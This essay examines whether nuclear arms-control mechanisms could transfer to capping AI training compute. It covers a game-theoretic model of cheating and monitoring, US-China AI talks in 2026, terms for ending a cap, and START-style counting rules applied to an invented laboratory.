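Other researchers think that governments can count compute. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them treat chips much as nuclear inspectors treat uranium. In Hatz's account, Sastry and colleagues argue that chips give governments leverage that data and algorithms don't, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. They also note that chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that the release of a trained model's weights has no close nuclear parallel. Once anyone can download the weights, a government can't recall them by controlling chips.

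The claim that counting would miss the danger is harder to answer. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, though the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, a measurement that experts on both sides could check against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent test for AI that can reveal a harmful outcome before it happens and that experts everywhere would accept.

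A cap can work without such a test if it limits harmful and harmless uses together. The limit on silos applied regardless of where the missiles were aimed. A cap on AI training would do much more harm, because it might delay medical research, which the cap on warheads did not. Dodge and Hochberg's point about general-purpose technology is therefore better as an argument about what a cap would sacrifice than as proof that one is impossible.

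Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides examples of failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they are not enough to support this argument. Copying a particular mechanism requires AI to resemble missiles in the ways that made the mechanism work, and Hatz accepts that direct transfer requires closer similarity.

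### A visible act that leaves time to respond

This premise was partly true for missiles. Uploading warheads takes months on submarines, where Russia might not detect it, and perhaps years on land-based missiles. The United States could tolerate some uncertainty about Russian missiles because its own submarines at sea would survive an attack.

For AI, the forbidden act is a training run over the cap. The 100,000-chip cluster could pass a cap of 10^24 operations in seven hours, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. But one such run would rarely be decisive, so a better measure of the time to respond is how long a cheater would need to turn secret training into an advantage the other side couldn't reverse.

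Gan models this for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop trying to make their AI more capable but continue safety research. They also keep adding chips, so each country's computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that extra compute brings diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year.

If the follower secretly restarts, it advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader already knows. Absorption closes about 11 percent of the gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows, and a follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. If it waits a year before cheating, it has more chips and needs 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7. Throughout, the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

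The model then asks whether both governments would still want the agreement. Gan assigns each of them a value for every outcome:

- 3.2 for a secret advance that the other side fails to answer in time
- 2.5 for mutual restraint, before paying for monitoring
- 1.0 for an open race
- 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, but only 1.0 if it is, because the other side then resumes the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent, since its expected payoff is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5.

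The inspectors must achieve that 32 percent within the follower's catch-up time. As this time shrinks, they need more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. This monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start, 1.46 after 18 months and 1.80 after 24. The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months, and from then on at least one country would rather race.

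The table shows how that date moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to Gan's example | Catch-up time needed | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 months | Month 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
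| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never starts |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 months | Never starts |

Shared safety research helps because it makes restraint safer, and therefore more valuable, without speeding up a cheater. Unlike the other dates, month 31.8 marks the point when too little of the model's assumed 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up.

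These dates are illustrations and are not suitable for planning a treaty. Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that falling behind even temporarily is a serious loss. The second assumption matters a great deal because, in the baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first.

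Oddly, making a race more dangerous can also prevent cooperation. If Gan uses the scenario's estimate that a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond isn't credible.

Deterrence is also limited here, because with a 32 percent chance of discovery, 68 percent of attempts would succeed. To hold the success rate to 10 percent, a government would need monitoring that costs about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what either country would pay.

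The time to respond shrinks because the cheater's research capacity grows, and this general result is more useful than the dates. If both countries also stopped adding chips, Gan's equations would give a constant catch-up time, provided nothing else made research more productive. This suggests changing the argument's conclusion to say that governments may be able to cap AI without dismantling chips, but a long agreement will probably have to limit new ones. The missile treaties needed such a rule less, because the number of empty places on a given missile didn't double every six months.

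Cheaper monitoring is the other obvious remedy, but Gan counts only its cost in resources, not the risk that inspectors will learn secrets. If Daley is right that fear of this risk can add to demands for still stricter checks, some monitoring will be harder to agree on than its cost in resources suggests.

### Equal gains from equal restraint

The Soviet Union and the United States each had enough weapons to destroy the other, so both could accept similar limits without becoming defenseless. Equal limits still left the two sides with unequal reserves, which Russia resented, but the premise was true enough for them to agree to several treaties.

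Dodge and Hochberg think it fails for AI. They argue that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so an agreement that slows everyone helps China. They also expect China to cheat. They say courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other countries knew about and did not punish, and a long list of Soviet violations. They advise advancing as fast as possible.

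The history is less one-sided, since the State Department found that Russia kept to START I's central limits for all 15 years. And if both countries agree to stop, the leader keeps its lead unless the other side cheats and nobody notices in time. Much of this disagreement about gains is therefore about monitoring and the time to respond.

Nuclear history also suggests that the country that is behind may refuse a limit that would make its disadvantage permanent, whereas Dodge and Hochberg expect it to welcome one. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) note in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller. Hatz describes how the Soviet Union similarly rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, as an attempt to preserve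 American dominance. China might view an AI freeze that left the United States ahead in much the same way.

Making the two countries more equal would make equal limits seem fairer, but in Gan's model it also shortens the time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months. If the two are equal in capability as well, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if the cheater needs as much progress as an unpaused program makes in its first 12 months, but it can't start if six months' worth is enough.

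### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on AI capability. When President Trump hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling serious incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the meeting left unresolved.

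*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

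Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterward that they favored "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump spoke against strong AI regulation. Bessent later named a more specific result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not take major military action autonomously.

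The two countries still compete openly over chips. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the major remaining disputes. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Bessent calling the American technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

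Arms controllers would call most of this confidence-building. Fujimoto and Benz explain that such measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without setting limits. The promise about military decisions goes further, but it governs how armed forces use AI and covers nothing that inspectors could count. So the talks show that both governments see some shared danger, but not that either would gain from equal restraint in building stronger models. The new chip controls suggest that Washington prefers unequal restraint.

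A supporter of caps could reply that small steps come first. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, recommends a Cold War approach in which one power voluntarily takes a step to reduce risk and keeps pressing the others to match it. McNamara thought the European Union was the most likely to go first, partly because it trails in AI and would benefit if the race slowed. McNamara also notes that a global treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect about 25 years after the first ones were built. AI developers may reach dangerous capabilities in much less time.

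### How a cap would end

A government may find a cap easier to accept if it knows how the cap will end. Finke examined eight earlier agreements or pairs of agreements, including START I, the Paris climate agreement and the 1922 treaty limiting warships. None set out conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most dealt only with what happens when one country wants to leave before the goal is met.

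Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped training compute and proposes these terms:

- The cap lasts five years. During that time a new organization works out what would make it safe to raise the limit.
- Those conditions must cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.
- If the countries can't agree on the conditions after five years, they can extend the cap by two years or end it.
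- A country can withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice.

The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data center. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to train a model at the limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The fastest construction of a leading data center so far took about four months, so the members would have that long to react. START I required six months' notice, and New START required three.

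Finke prefers conditions for ending the cap that accurately reflect the danger over ones that are easy to verify. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and companies that expect the cap to end can spend its last months preparing to race. Conditions based on safety research would be more accurate, but researchers don't yet agree on what those conditions should be. Leaving the decision to a new organization postpones that debate, which seems sensible as long as the cap works in the meantime.

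The cap might not work for long enough. If training efficiency triples every year, a run at the 10^24 cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would match today's 10^26 runs after about four years, before Finke's first term was over. Extending the cap would also require agreement, so one large country could end it by refusing. New START lapsed in a similar way, when the United States didn't answer Russia's offer to keep the treaty's limits.

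### Three borrowed rules on one imagined laboratory (analysis)

The missile treaties contain rules that might fix some of these weaknesses. The laboratory below and its numbers are invented, and the conclusions are analysis, not findings from any source.

The laboratory owns the 100,000-chip cluster. It has trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, just under a limit of 10^26, and has made forty versions of it. A test of dangerous skills is scored from 0 to 100, and the law forbids anyone to use a model that scores above 50. The public version scores 35, but an internal version with better software and longer reasoning scores 62.

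**Every version would count at the highest ability any version has shown.** START I counted a new type of missile as carrying the most reentry vehicles its owner had tested on it. Under the same rule, each of the forty versions would count as 62, and the laboratory couldn't get around the limit by releasing a weak version and keeping the strong one for its staff.

But the rule would penalize laboratories that test carefully. Suppose that every version has a true score of 45 and that each test has a random error of about 3 points. The highest of forty scores will then be about 51 or 52 on average, so a laboratory that tests every version will probably break the limit by chance, while one that tests a single version probably won't. Warhead counts had no such error, and the treaty could also rely on the owner's need to test its missiles, whereas a laboratory can use a skill it has never formally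 measured. Outside testers would therefore have to choose the versions and the number of attempts, and repeat the test to confirm any score near the limit.

The rule also needs a definition of "version". If it covers every model trained on the strong model's outputs, the rule will apply to small models that can do little harm. But the laboratory can train a nearly identical model with a clean record if the definition covers only copies with the same weights.

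An AI agreement could cap a laboratory's installed chips. START I's cap on throw-weight counted each missile's full throw-weight, whatever the missile carried. A similar rule would count the combined top speed of all the laboratory's chips, whether they were training a model or serving customers. Inspectors could check the total using site visits and serial numbers, without seeing any code.

A cap at the laboratory's present size would not enforce the limit on training, because the cluster could still complete about thirteen runs of 10^26 operations a year. To make a run above 10^26 impossible within a year, the cap would have to be about 7,900 chips. The laboratory would have to give up 92 percent of its chips, whereas START's cap required the Soviet Union to give up 46 percent of its throw-weight. Adopting a chip cap that strict would mean abandoning the idea of limiting AI without dismantling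 the hardware.

A freeze at the present size would only slow the loss of response time in Gan's model, not stop it. If computing power would otherwise double every six months while efficiency triples every year, the laboratory's effective computing power would grow twelvefold a year. A freeze would cut that to threefold. The rule would have to cover rented chips too, because the laboratory could otherwise use somebody else's data center.

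**The compute limit could fall on a schedule.** START I gave its parties seven years to come down to its final limits. For AI, the law could divide the limit by three every year to offset a threefold annual gain in efficiency. Starting from a limit of 10^26 operations, the laboratory could train with 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three.

This works only if the guess about efficiency is right. The table shows the largest legal run as a multiple of the original limit. A value of 1 means the schedule has kept the strongest permitted model at its original level.

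| Actual yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 11 | 37 |

All three rates come from published estimates. A schedule that is too slow lets ability rise almost unnoticed, and one that is too fast rules out harmless uses for no benefit. An expert panel could correct the rate each year, but that would give the laboratory a reason to hide its best methods from the panel.

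The laboratory would also hurry to train its largest model just before each reduction. The model it already had would be more than twice the legal size after a year. The law would have to make owners retire such models or let them keep an advantage that newcomers could never legally match. Finke's plan raises the limit as safety improves. The two approaches could be combined, so that the limit fell by default and rose only when the agreed conditions were met.

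START's reductions stopped at a fixed number, but reductions in the AI compute limit would continue for as long as methods improved. After eight years the limit would be about 1.5 × 10^22 operations. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each could exceed that in 27 days, so inspectors would need to monitor equipment that fits in a closet.
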